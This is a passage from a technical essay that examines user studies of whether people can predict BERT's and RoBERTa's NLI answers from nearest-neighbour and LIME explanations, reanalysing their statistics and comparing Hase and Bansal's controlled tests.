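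That inference is sensible, but it may be wrong, because BERT's answers on this template depend heavily on the profession. A participant could not tell from the three neighbours that swapping one profession for another could change the answer.

### Finding the neighbours

Nearest-neighbour retrieval finds similar examples using the model's internal representations instead of a researcher's judgement. By its final hidden layer, the network has turned a sentence pair into a vector (a long list of numbers), from which the output layer computes the three label scores. Two pairs with nearly identical vectors therefore get nearly identical scores, even if they look very different to a reader.

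Retrieval takes four steps:

1. Run the model on every item in a pool of candidates and store the final-layer vectors.
2. Run the model on the test item to get its vector.
3. Measure the distance from that vector to every stored one.
4. Show the participant the five closest items.

The third step needs a definition of distance, and here the paper is inconsistent. Tarunesh and colleagues say in their main text that they used cosine distance, but the instructions shown to participants say L2 distance. For two vectors *u* and *v*, these are

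$$d_{\cos}(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}, \qquad d_{L2}(u,v) = \lVert u - v \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}.$$

Cosine distance compares only the vectors' directions. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between their endpoints, so it also depends on their lengths.

Real vectors of this kind have hundreds of entries, but two entries are enough to show the difference. Suppose the test item's vector is (3, 4) and the pool holds four items.

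| Stored item | Vector | Cosine distance | L2 distance | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 8) | 0.00 | 5.00 | Contradiction |
| B | (4, 3) | 0.04 | 1.41 | Entailment |
| C | (0, 5) | 0.20 | 3.16 | Entailment |
| D | (−3, 4) | 0.72 | 6.00 | Neutral |

For item B, the dot product *u* · *v* is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Each pair of entries differs by 1, so the L2 distance is √2, or about 1.41.

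If the screen showed two neighbours, choosing them by cosine distance would give A and B, which have different answers. Choosing them by L2 distance would give B and C, and the participant would see entailment twice. A points in exactly the same direction as the test item but is twice as long, and cosine distance doesn't depend on length.

The discrepancy probably mattered less in the experiment than it does in this example. If all the vectors have the same length *r*, then

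$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2r^2 \, d_{\cos}(u,v),$$

and both measures rank the neighbours identically. BERT and RoBERTa end each layer with a normalisation step that tends to keep the lengths similar, so the two measures would often agree on the closest items. Anyone trying to repeat the study would still need to know which one to use.

### Three stages

Tarunesh and colleagues ran the experiment in three stages, which they labelled by model and by source of neighbours.

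| Stage | System X | Source of the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | BERT | MultiNLI |
| B2 | BERT | The template suite |
| R2 | RoBERTa | The template suite |

The neighbours in B1 were ordinary prose from BERT's training data, whereas the test items were short, artificial sentences. The pair closest to a test item by BERT's measure could easily share nothing with it that a reader would notice.

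B2 removed this obstacle by drawing the neighbours from the suite itself. The researchers excluded items from the test item's own template because the five neighbours of "Janet, but not Stephen, is a dancer" might well otherwise have been the same sentence with other names and jobs. Participants could then have copied the neighbours' answer and scored full marks on any template where BERT always gives the same answer.

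The exclusion covered only the test item's own template, so its neighbours could still come from closely related templates. Many templates have a counterpart that differs only in the hypothesis.

How much a neighbour from a related template helps depends on the model. RoBERTa appears to output entailment for nearly all the birth-year items, so such a neighbour would lead a participant to the right prediction. BERT's answers to those items change with the wording, so a neighbour containing "earlier than" would mislead a participant about an item containing "before".

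Comparing B1 with B2 shows the effect of changing the source of neighbours for BERT. Comparing B2 with R2 shows the effect of replacing BERT with RoBERTa, which can change the answers on the screen. RoBERTa also has its own internal representation, so it can select different neighbours for the same test item, and LIME can highlight different words in them. A difference between B2 and R2 could therefore come from the answers, the neighbours or the highlighted words.

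### What the participants scored

With MultiNLI neighbours, the participants correctly predicted an average of 58.7 of BERT's 125 labels. Neighbours from the suite raised this to 61.4.

| Stage | Correct predictions, of 125 | Agreement between participants, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 58.7 (47.0%) | 74.75 (59.8%) |
| B2 | 61.4 (49.1%) | 79.8 (63.8%) |

Switching to more recognisable neighbours thus raised the average participant's score by fewer than three correct predictions, while agreement among participants rose by about five items. In both stages, participants agreed with one another much more often than with BERT.

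Tarunesh and colleagues report RoBERTa's results as gains over BERT of 12.5% in accuracy and 2.62% in agreement. These figures could be relative increases, so that 61.4 grows by an eighth, or percentage points added to 49.1%. The accuracy in R2 differs considerably between the two readings.

| Reading of the gains over B2 | Correct predictions in R2 | Agreement in R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative increase | about 69 (55.3%) | about 82 (65.5%) |
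| Percentage points | about 77 (61.6%) | about 83 (66.5%) |

On either reading, the participants' accuracy rose several times as much when RoBERTa replaced BERT as when the suite replaced MultiNLI. Their agreement with one another barely changed.

Tarunesh and colleagues conclude that people could use behavioural information to generalise "much better" to RoBERTa's answers than to BERT's. This fits BERT's greater inconsistency within templates, because a model that treats similar sentences alike should be easier to predict from examples. The paper's title suggests that people have more reason to trust RoBERTa.

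Their claim is only comparative. They don't say that people predict RoBERTa well, and they describe generalising from observations of either model as "non-trivial". They also argued that researchers should change what they measure. In their view, the field had paid little attention to whether new systems were becoming more predictable, and reporting behaviour by type of reasoning was a step towards finding out. The later paper on Microsoft's larger suite describes the user study more cautiously. Its abstract says the study investigates whether people can generalise much better for some models than for others, but doesn't say which model people predicted better.

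### How they made their predictions

The researchers also interviewed the participants. According to these interviews, answers in B1 were often "random", which is plausible because people in that stage had to relate telephone conversations to sentences about dancers. Some participants said that they had relied entirely on the highlighted words and the answers shown. Six of the ten participants thought RoBERTa was easier to predict, but this small majority supports the researchers' conclusion less strongly than the scores do.

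If participants relied on the answers shown, those scores may not reflect an understanding of the model. Someone who sees entailment beside four of the five neighbours can predict entailment without understanding the model or even reading the sentences, as a short program could. That person's accuracy measures how often the model gives the same answer to a test item as to its neighbours, which depends on the model and the retrieval method.

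Participants who looked for a general rule had a different difficulty, because the models don't always follow one. On the items about purple balls, the models output contradiction, as if they were following the conventions of conversation. The paper on Microsoft's suite contrasts this with the premise "Silverware and plate lie on the table. Barbara asked for the plate" and the hypothesis that Barbara also asked for the silverware. In conversation, this too would count as a contradiction, but the models output neutral, which is the strictly logical answer. A participant who had correctly inferred the conversational rule from the first case would predict the wrong output for the second.

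### Whether neighbours reveal anything about the model

Low scores in B1 and B2 have at least two possible explanations. The participants may have missed useful information about BERT in the neighbours, or the neighbours may have contained little. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020) studied the same kind of retrieval on NLI models without human participants. Its results favour the first explanation, with some reservations.

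They used the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa and looked for neighbours among the examples each model was fine-tuned on. They represented each sentence pair by a vector, the final-layer output for a marker that opens the input, which worked better than averaging over all the words. They then rescaled every entry of the vectors by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which stops a few widely varying entries from dominating the distances.

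Rajani and colleagues let the neighbours vote on the label of a new item, with closer neighbours counting for more. If *dᵢ* is the squared L2 distance to neighbour *i* and *K* is the set of nearest neighbours, the weight of its vote is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-d_i/T)}{\sum_{j \in K} \exp(-d_j/T)}.$$

The constant *T* controls how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. In the earlier example, the three closest items by L2 distance were B, C and A, with squared distances of 2, 10 and 25. If *T* is 8, their weights are 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. If we use the answers in that table as their labels, entailment gets 96% of the vote and contradiction 4%. A participant who copies the neighbours' answers uses a cruder version of this procedure, in which all five votes count equally.

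To test whether the neighbours are related to what a model has learned, Rajani and colleagues trained BERT on 1,666 pairs from SNLI, an older NLI dataset. They then removed the 10% of training pairs that appeared most often as neighbours and trained BERT again from the start. Its performance fell by 4.6% on average over three runs, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number of pairs at random. When they raised the share to 30%, performance fell by a further 6%, compared with 4% for random removal.

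So BERT depends more on the pairs that retrieval often selects than on others. The researchers go further and take the experiment to verify that a model's prediction on a test item is highly correlated with that item's neighbours in the training set. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they removed pairs that were frequent neighbours overall and measured overall performance. To test the claim, they would have had to remove one item's neighbours and see whether the model's answer to that item changed. Each pair also affects the model much more in a training set of 1,666 pairs than in one the size of MultiNLI.

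This evidence bears most directly on stage B1, where the neighbours came from BERT's training data. Neither model was trained on the items in the suite, so those items can show how the model treats similar input but can't have caused its behaviour. Yet participants did slightly better with the suite items as neighbours, which suggests that being able to see the resemblance mattered more than any link to the model's training.

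Rajani and colleagues also give examples in which neighbours reveal a shortcut. In one, the premise is that a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumps into the air, and the hypothesis is that his feet are not touching the ground. The true label is entailment, but BERT output contradiction. The four nearest training pairs had little to do with jumping and instead involved boxers, a woman drinking from a bottle, a woman with dogs and a young lady running past a cone. All four were contradictions that mentioned colours, such as purple shorts and black boots. The researchers suspected that BERT had learned to associate colour words with contradiction. When they ran LIME on the misclassified item, the colours were among the most influential words.

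They then trained BERT on a larger set of 8,330 pairs, which included versions that crowdworkers had minimally edited to change the true label. This corrected the error about the jumping man but created a new one. The new training set contained many more pairs with "not", and BERT began to treat the word as a sign of contradiction. For a hypothesis saying that one man is dressed up for a night out "while the other is not", its answer changed from the correct label, neutral, to contradiction. All four nearest neighbours now had "not" in the hypothesis, and LIME gave that word the highest weight. Across the test data, BERT's accuracy on entailment items containing negation was 10% lower with the larger training set than with the smaller one.

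These examples combine neighbours with highlighted words, as the screens in the System X experiment did. The neighbours can suggest a pattern, and the highlights can help to confirm it. But the people who spotted these patterns were specialists examining an error they already knew about, with the true label, the model's wrong answer and as much time as they liked. The Olympiad participants had to notice the pattern first and then decide whether it would determine an answer they hadn't seen. Rajani and colleagues also chose which examples to print, and they don't report how often the neighbours of a misclassified item reveal a recognisable shortcut.

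Another of their experiments shows how neighbours can mislead. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of the 1,666 training pairs, then flagged the nearest neighbour of a new item whenever the neighbour's label differed from BERT's answer to that item. This method found 73% of the planted errors, and 84% of the pairs it flagged were mislabelled. If participants had seen the neighbours' dataset labels, some labels would therefore have differed from the model's answer only because an annotator had made a mistake. Tarunesh and colleagues avoided this by showing the model's own output for each neighbour.

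A model's prediction can differ from its neighbours' labels even when there are no labelling errors. Rajani and colleagues used the neighbours' labels in place of the model's prediction whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. On ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool NLI models, this raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 44.4% to 47.9% and BERT's from 47.2% to 48.5%. It made almost no difference on the ordinary SNLI test set. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had built another test set from patterns like the one about the judge and the lawyer. On one group of its items, where a grammatical shortcut wrongly suggests entailment, the method raised BERT's accuracy from 18.2% to 24.6%.

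The neighbours' vote can be more accurate than the model only on items where the two differ. On those items, a person who followed the vote would give the true label more often than the model does, but would fail to predict the model's answer.

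## What the BERT and RoBERTa numbers can and cannot show

The ten participants in the System X experiment correctly predicted 47.0% of BERT's labels with neighbours from MultiNLI and 49.1% with neighbours from the suite. Both results are above the 33.3% expected from guessing randomly among three labels.

A third is a low baseline, though. Neutral items are hard to generate from templates, and they are less common than entailment or contradiction items in Microsoft's larger suite. BERT also outputs neutral less often than it should. Tarunesh and colleagues report its accuracy on five templates whose true label is neutral, and on four of them it outputs neutral for fewer than one item in five. If BERT output neutral for a tenth of the test items, a participant who noticed this and guessed at random between entailment and contradiction would match it 45% of the time.

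### Shared mistakes

Tarunesh and colleagues report average accuracy and average agreement separately. They don't combine the two, which would show how often participants made the same mistake.

Suppose two participants each predict BERT's label correctly on 49.1% of items, make their errors independently and divide those errors evenly between the two wrong labels. They are both right on 0.491², or 24.1%, of items. They are both wrong on 25.9%, and on half of those they pick the same wrong label. Their expected agreement is therefore 24.1% + 12.9%, or about 37%, whereas the real participants agreed on 63.8% of items.

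Some of that agreement must have been on wrong answers. Write *A* for average accuracy, *G* for average agreement and *W* for the share of items on which two participants make the same wrong prediction. Two people can't both be right more often than they are right individually, so at most 49.1% of the items can be shared correct predictions. The rest of the agreement, at least 14.7% of the items, consists of shared errors. There is also an upper limit, because two people can share an error only where both are wrong. Together, the limits are

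$$G - A \;\le\; W \;\le\; \frac{G + 1 - 2A}{2}.$$

The table applies them to each stage, with both readings of the ambiguous RoBERTa result.

| Stage | Accuracy | Agreement | Agreement if errors were independent | Same wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (BERT, MultiNLI neighbours) | 47.0% | 59.8% | 36.1% | 12.8–32.9% |
| B2 (BERT, suite neighbours) | 49.1% | 63.8% | 37.1% | 14.7–32.8% |
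| R2 (RoBERTa), relative increase | 55.3% | 65.5% | 40.5% | 10.3–27.5% |
| R2 (RoBERTa), percentage points | 61.6% | 66.5% | 45.3% | 4.8–21.6% |

So when two participants agreed about BERT in B2, they were wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They shared a partly mistaken picture of BERT, but it may not have come from the explanations, since ten people who read English well will tend to give similar answers anyway.

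### Assuming that the model is right

A participant can predict a model's outputs without learning anything about the model. Under the *true-label strategy*, the participant works out the correct label for each item, ignores everything else on the screen and predicts that the model will output that label. The participant's prediction accuracy then equals the model's accuracy.

Over the whole suite, RoBERTa is 8.8 percentage points more accurate than BERT, or 14.8% in relative terms. Someone who ignored every explanation and always predicted that the model would give the correct label would therefore find RoBERTa more predictable. This strategy would produce slightly more than the 12.5% gain that Tarunesh and colleagues observed if that gain is relative, and about 70% of it if the gain is in percentage points.

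The agreement figures also fit this explanation. A person who follows the true-label strategy makes the same predictions whichever model is behind System X, so replacing BERT with RoBERTa changes how many of those predictions are right but not how much participants agree with each other. In the experiment, accuracy rose considerably and agreement barely changed. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it would also appear if participants did change their predictions, but moved together from shared errors to shared correct predictions.

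The MultiNLI stage may even have encouraged people to assume that the model was right. B1 drew its neighbours from MultiNLI's validation set, not from BERT's training data. BERT is right on roughly 85% of such pairs, so most of BERT's answers that people saw were probably correct. The test items, however, came from templates that BERT often gets wrong.

Whether the true-label strategy explains the result depends on how accurate the two models were on the 125 test items, and the paper doesn't give those figures. Tarunesh and colleagues chose the 25 templates to balance the accuracy bins. If they put five templates in each of BERT's bins, its average accuracy on them must be between 40% and 60%, and the strategy would match BERT on about 50 to 75 items. The participants' averages, 58.7 and 61.4 items, are both in that range, so it is quite possible that the neighbours and highlights did not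 help them at all.

The RoBERTa result is harder to interpret because Tarunesh and colleagues don't say which model's accuracy they balanced, or whether they kept the same templates when they changed models. If they chose new templates balanced over RoBERTa's bins, RoBERTa's accuracy would also be between 40% and 60%, and the strategy would no longer systematically favour it. If they kept templates balanced over BERT's bins, the gap between the models could be much wider than 8.8 points.

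### Consistent errors

Alternatively, RoBERTa may really be easier to learn because it treats similar items alike. Its accuracy is between 20% and 80% on only about half as many templates as BERT's.

In an invented example, three models each label ten items from a template whose true label is contradiction. One observer always predicts the true label. Another has seen enough of each model's answers to know which label it usually outputs on this template, and always predicts that label.

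| Model's outputs | Model's accuracy | True-label strategy | Predicting the usual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment 10 times | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Entailment 5 times, contradiction 5 times | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Contradiction 10 times | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A consistent model is predictable even when it is always wrong, so RoBERTa's consistency is a good reason to expect that people could learn to predict it better than they could predict BERT.

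But RoBERTa is also more accurate on many of the templates where BERT is inconsistent. Tarunesh and colleagues report results for 29 templates that they found interesting, and BERT is in the middle range on nine of them.

| Example of a hypothesis, and what the premise states | True label | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary is from Canada (she is) | Entailment | 57.1% | 100.0% |
| Charles is from Russia (he is from France) | Contradiction | 46.0% | 49.5% |
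| Nancy is poorer than Emily (she is) | Entailment | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Anna is smarter than Julia (Julia is smarter) | Contradiction | 45.9% | 88.9% |
| Jane is now facing north (she was, but turned round) | Contradiction | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| The history class is after lunch (it is) | Entailment | 50.0% | 88.6% |
| The meeting is before lunch (it is after) | Contradiction | 64.2% | 96.0% |
| Barbara borrowed money from Laura (she lent it) | Contradiction | 24.0% | 71.5% |
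| Peter also asked for the pin (he asked for the pitcher) | Neutral | 33.8% | 99.8% |
| Average | | 45.3% | 77.2% |

On these nine templates, the true-label strategy would do 32 points better with RoBERTa than with BERT. Someone who knew only whether the model is usually right or usually wrong on each template would correctly predict whether it gets an item right for 61% of items with BERT and 88% with RoBERTa, a gap of 27 points. Both explanations predict a large advantage for RoBERTa, so finding one doesn't show which explanation is correct.

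The nine templates are a biased sample, because choosing templates on which BERT's answers are inconsistent is bound to make RoBERTa look more consistent. But spreading the test templates evenly across BERT's bins would introduce the same bias, because it would double the share of templates in BERT's middle range.

The paper reports participants' scores only as averages over all the templates. Breaking them down by template would help show whether participants had learned how the models behave or had assumed that the models were right. On the items about Margaret *not* being from Russia, a participant who had learned how "not" affects the models would predict contradiction, whereas one who assumed that the model was right would predict entailment. The four birth-year templates would also be a fair test, because the two models are about equally accurate on them. A participant who always predicted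 the true label would score about the same on RoBERTa as on BERT, but one who had learned to expect entailment from RoBERTa would score far higher.

Another option is to choose models for which accuracy and consistency don't go together. Tarunesh and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. It is less accurate than BERT on the suite, at 54.6%, but slightly more consistent, with 52 templates in the middle range instead of 58. If people predicted DistilBERT better than BERT, accuracy could hardly be the reason. The difference in consistency is small, though, so such an experiment would need many participants. A version of RoBERTa with further training on ANLI and other datasets might work better. It is only 2.9 points more accurate than the RoBERTa in the experiment, and the researchers found it more consistent within templates.

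### Copying the answers on the screen

Tarunesh and colleagues call their neighbours with LIME highlights a "baseline", meaning a basic explanation to compare others with. They did not include the more usual kind of baseline, in which participants predict the same items with no explanation, although Hase and Bansal had included one a year earlier. Without it, we cannot tell how many of the 61.4 correct predictions in B2 were due to what participants saw on the screen.

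The design doesn't separate the effects of the different parts of the explanation either. Participants who relied on both the highlights and the answers might have done just as well with the answers alone. The highlights could even have lowered scores by drawing attention to words that had no influence on the test item.

Another useful comparison would have been a short program that copies the most common answer among the five neighbours. The researchers chose not to train a machine-learning model to predict BERT and RoBERTa because they thought it would add confounding factors. But this program needs no training, and they already had the data to compute its score.

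That score would change how we read the human results. If copying matched BERT on 70% of the test items, the participants, who scored 49.1%, would have done better by ignoring the sentences and copying. A copying score of 35% would mean that they had learned something they couldn't get from the answers alone. And if copying scored higher on RoBERTa than on BERT by as much as the participants did, the experiment would have shown that RoBERTa's neighbours are a better guide to its answers, but little about human understanding.

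In their main text, Tarunesh and colleagues describe choosing five neighbours for each test item, but their instructions to participants describe five neighbours for the whole group of five test items. In the second case, the program would copy the majority label and give it to all five items. If the model outputs entailment for three of them and contradiction for two, the program can't get more than three right. It would therefore predict a consistent model better, whether or not that model was accurate.

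### Practice and sample size

Participants made predictions for BERT in both B1 and B2 before the researchers repeated the second stage with RoBERTa. By then, each had made 250 predictions. They knew System X had changed, but they were used to the task and had seen many of BERT's answers to items from the suite. Some of what they had learned from those answers would carry over, since the two models share several patterns, such as outputting contradiction when "not" appears in certain hypotheses.

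Practice alone probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Between B1 and B2, participants had both practice and more recognisable neighbours to help them, yet the average rose by only 2.7 correct predictions. Between B2 and R2, it rose by about 8 or 16, depending on how the result is read. To explain that rise alone, practice would have to have had a much larger effect the second time. Having half of the participants start with RoBERTa would have shown whether it did.

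Chance differences between participants are also unlikely to explain the RoBERTa result. The paper gives a spread of 6.8 items around both BERT averages. If this is the standard deviation among the ten participants, each average has a standard error of 6.8/√10, or about 2.2 items. If we treat the two averages as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 3.0 items. The improvement from B1 to B2 is smaller than this standard error and could easily be noise. If the spread in R2 is similar, the rise for RoBERTa would be at least two and a half standard errors.

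The choice of templates is a bigger source of uncertainty than the number of people. The 125 items were not 125 separate tests, because they came in groups of five that differed only in the words filling the slots. If ρ is the correlation between outcomes on items from the same template, the effective number of items is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{125}{1 + 4\rho}.$$

If ρ, the correlation between scores on items from the same template, is 0.5, the 125 items provide about as much information as 42 unrelated ones. If a model gives every item in a template the same label and a participant predicts a single label for the whole template, ρ is 1 and there are effectively 25 items. The standard error of a score near 50% is then 10 percentage points, instead of 4.5 for 125 unrelated items. Recruiting more people wouldn't reduce it, since everybody saw the same templates. Comparing two models on the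 same templates removes part of this error, but a different set of 25 might still have produced a noticeably different gap. RoBERTa's consistency makes the problem worse, because five nearly identical answers provide little more information than one.

### Disagreement about the true labels

If all ten participants had followed the true-label strategy and agreed about the labels, they would have agreed on every prediction. They agreed on only about 60–64% of the predictions for BERT, so either they often departed from the strategy or they disagreed about what the sentences implied.

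Recent studies of *human label variation*, where annotators give the same item different labels, show how large the second effect can be. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) asked five annotators to label 225 SNLI sentence pairs that earlier annotators had marked neutral. All five chose the same label for only 105. Hong, Chen and colleagues (*Agree, Disagree, Explain*, 2025) analysed two sets of MultiNLI pairs, VariErr and LiveNLI, with four annotators for each. All four agreed on 44% of the pairs in VariErr and 22% in LiveNLI.

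Counting the pairs of annotators who agree on each item converts these results to the measure Tarunesh and colleagues used. Four annotators make six pairs, so a three-to-one split gives three agreeing pairs, or 50%. Averaging over all items gives the following figures.

| Task | Average agreement between two people |
|---|---|
| Labelling items from the template suite | about 87% |
| Labelling SNLI pairs (Riedler and colleagues) | 73% |
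| Labelling MultiNLI pairs in VariErr (Hong and colleagues) | 67% |
| Predicting BERT in B2 | 64% |
| Predicting BERT in B1 | 60% |
| Labelling MultiNLI pairs in LiveNLI (Hong and colleagues) | 50% |

So people can disagree as much as the participants did even when they are only labelling sentences, not predicting a model. They aren't necessarily guessing when they disagree. Riedler and colleagues had annotators rate their confidence from 1 to 6, and it averaged 4.67 on pairs where they split three to two, compared with 5.39 on pairs where they all agreed.

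One example from Hong and colleagues appears in both MultiNLI sets. The premise describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency and what would count as evidence for or against them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Three of the four LiveNLI annotators chose contradiction, while three of the four VariErr annotators chose neutral. Two LiveNLI annotators gave essentially the same reason, that the text doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. They understood the sentences the same way but disagreed about the label. Two participants could likewise have the same idea of System X and predict different labels.

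The template items, however, are much less ambiguous than those in VariErr, which come from a collection of pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had backed the majority label. Participants' predictions in B2 fell 36 percentage points short of full agreement. If participants agreed about the true labels as often as the suite's two annotators did, disagreement about those labels would account for roughly 13 of those points. In that case, most of the shortfall must have come from different ideas about BERT or from guesswork.

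The participants may have agreed less than the annotators did, since they had no training in formal logic. The suite's many negations and quantifiers are easy to misread, but the results in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) give no reason to think that negation alone would divide the participants. Choi studied 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 labels each. Annotators disagreed slightly more about hypotheses containing words such as "not", "few" and "most", but the grammatical features explained at most about 5% of the variation between items. The pairs were ordinary prose on which annotators had already disagreed, so the result may not carry over to short artificial sentences.

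Implicature is a more likely cause. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) lists implicature and presupposition among the features of language that lead annotators to choose different labels. These two capabilities account for 36 of the suite's 194 templates. On some implicature templates, the true-label strategy gives completely different scores depending on how a participant reads the sentence.

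If one participant reads the items about purple balls and silverware literally and labels them neutral, while another reads them conversationally and labels them contradictions, the models' accuracies on these templates show how well each participant would predict the models' labels.

| Reader's prediction | Purple balls, BERT | Purple balls, RoBERTa | Silverware, BERT | Silverware, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
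| Literal: neutral | 0% | 0% | 33.8% | 99.8% |
| Conversational: contradiction | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The literal reader would find RoBERTa far more predictable than BERT on the silverware items, while the conversational reader would find the two models equally predictable, even though neither reader has learned anything about the models. The readers would also disagree on every item from both templates, which would lower the agreement score even though each applied one rule consistently.

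Tarunesh and colleagues could have asked the ten participants to label the 125 items themselves before seeing any of System X's answers. By comparing those labels with System X's, they could have calculated each person's score under the true-label strategy. They could also have measured how often the participants disagreed about the sentences, and identified the items on which the explanations led participants to expect a mistake.

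## A controlled test of five kinds of explanation

A year before the System X experiment, Hase and Bansal ran one that avoided several of its problems. They measured how well people predicted a model before seeing any explanations, and they chose test items so that nobody could score well by assuming that the model was right. They found that explanations clearly improved people's predictions in only two cases, and the evidence for both is weaker than it looks.

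The test used two neural networks, both trained on simpler tasks than NLI. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other labelled a person's income as above or below $50,000 a year from data such as age and education. On the test data, they were right on 80.9% of the review sentences and 83.5% of the income records, compared with 50% for random guessing between two labels.

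### The explanations

The model labelled the review sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Four methods produced different explanations for this label.

| Method | What it provides | Explanation of this answer |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for five words | Five words with weights below 0.04, and a baseline of 0.91 |
| Anchor | Words that nearly guarantee the same output whenever they are present | "bittersweet" |
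| Decision boundary | A similar input with the opposite output, reached one edit at a time | "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events" |
| Prototype | The most similar case the model has learned | A sentence praising a first-time director |

Anchor is a later method by the inventors of LIME. A fifth method, the composite, showed participants all four kinds of explanation together.

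The prototype method needs its own network, which classifies by similarity. During training, this network learns a set of typical cases for each label, 40 per label for the film reviews. It turns a new input *x* into a vector *g*(*x*) and scores each label *c* by how close that vector is to the label's nearest prototype:

$$f(x)_c = \max_{p \in P_c} \exp\left(-\lVert g(x) - p \rVert^2\right).$$

Here *P*꜀ is the set of prototypes for label *c*. Suppose the squared distance is 0.5 to the nearest positive prototype and 1.2 to the nearest negative one. The scores are then 0.61 and 0.30, and the network outputs positive.

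A prototype is part of the network's calculation, so the explanation correctly identifies the case that decided the label. In the System X experiment, by contrast, the researchers looked up the neighbours separately, so the neighbours did not affect BERT's answers. However, participants who saw prototypes were predicting a different network from everyone else, though its accuracy was similar (80.6% on reviews and 81.9% on income records).

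### Four controls

Hase and Bansal kept the explained items apart from the test items. LIME's display includes the output that its linear model predicts, so a participant who sees the display for a test item can simply read off the answer. Earlier experimenters had used the same items for both purposes. (Written explanations can give the answer away too, in less obvious ways.)

They also measured a baseline, which the System X experiment lacked, by having participants make predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations.

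The researchers balanced the inputs so that participants could not do well by always giving the true label. The model's correct positives, correct negatives, wrong positives and wrong negatives each made up a quarter of the inputs, so this strategy would match the model half the time, no better than guessing. Participants knew about the balancing, and a screening test checked that they understood it.

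Finally, participants had to answer every item. An Anchor rule covers only inputs that contain certain words, so letting people skip the rest makes a narrow rule look more useful than it is. Suppose a rule covers 10 of 100 items and a participant gets nine of those right. The participant's accuracy is 90% on the covered items, but about 54% on all 100 if they have to guess on the other 90 and get half of them right.

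### Predicting twice

The forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The change in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions is the estimated effect of the explanations.

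In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with one. Half of the edits changed the model's output, so always answering "no change" would score 50%.

The sentence about the bittersweet film was edited to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the model's output changed to negative. After seeing explanations, participants gave only seven correct responses out of 13. The Anchor rule no longer applied because the edits had removed "bittersweet". LIME's tiny weights did not indicate that the edits would matter.

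The explanations worked better for "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", which LIME had marked as the main positive words. The output stayed positive. People using LIME or prototypes gave five correct responses out of six, up from three.

A program made the edits by swapping in related words, which produced phrases no reviewer would write, such as "devoid events". The test measures whether people can predict the model on such sentences, which may not be the same as predicting it on real reviews.

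The participants were 32 trained undergraduates who had all studied some computing or statistics at university. Hase and Bansal excluded three and tested ten a second time with different data and a different method. This produced 39 tests and 2,166 responses across ten combinations of method and data, or about four tests per combination.

### What changed

Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted 69.7% of the model's outputs in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test. The forward score is well above the 50% expected from the true-label strategy, so participants had some ability to tell when the model would be wrong, either from the 16 examples or by spotting inputs that looked likely to mislead it.

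The next table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy once participants had explanations, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns of results and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
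| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Two of the twenty changes are statistically significant at the 5% level: LIME on income records (p = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032). For LIME on film reviews, the case closest to NLI, the p-value is .834.

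That last figure leaves open whether LIME helps with text, because the interval runs from a loss of about nine points to a gain of almost eleven. A ten-point gain would matter a great deal. If LIME really raised accuracy on reviews by five points, a test with this margin of error would produce a significant result less than one time in five. The real effect would have to be about 14 points for the test to have an 80% chance of producing one.

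The results also do not establish that LIME works better on tables than on text. The two estimates differ by 10.3 points, but the margin of error on that difference is 13 points if we treat the estimates as independent.

The significant results have the opposite problem, because Hase and Bansal made so many comparisons. If no explanation had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value of .032 or lower with probability

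$$1 - (1 - 0.032)^{10} \approx 28\%.$$

If no explanation had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still have a 13% chance of producing at least one p-value of .014 or lower. A simple correction for ten comparisons lowers the significance threshold from .05 to .005, and neither result meets it. LIME's gain on income records is still the best evidence in the table for a useful explanation, but it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

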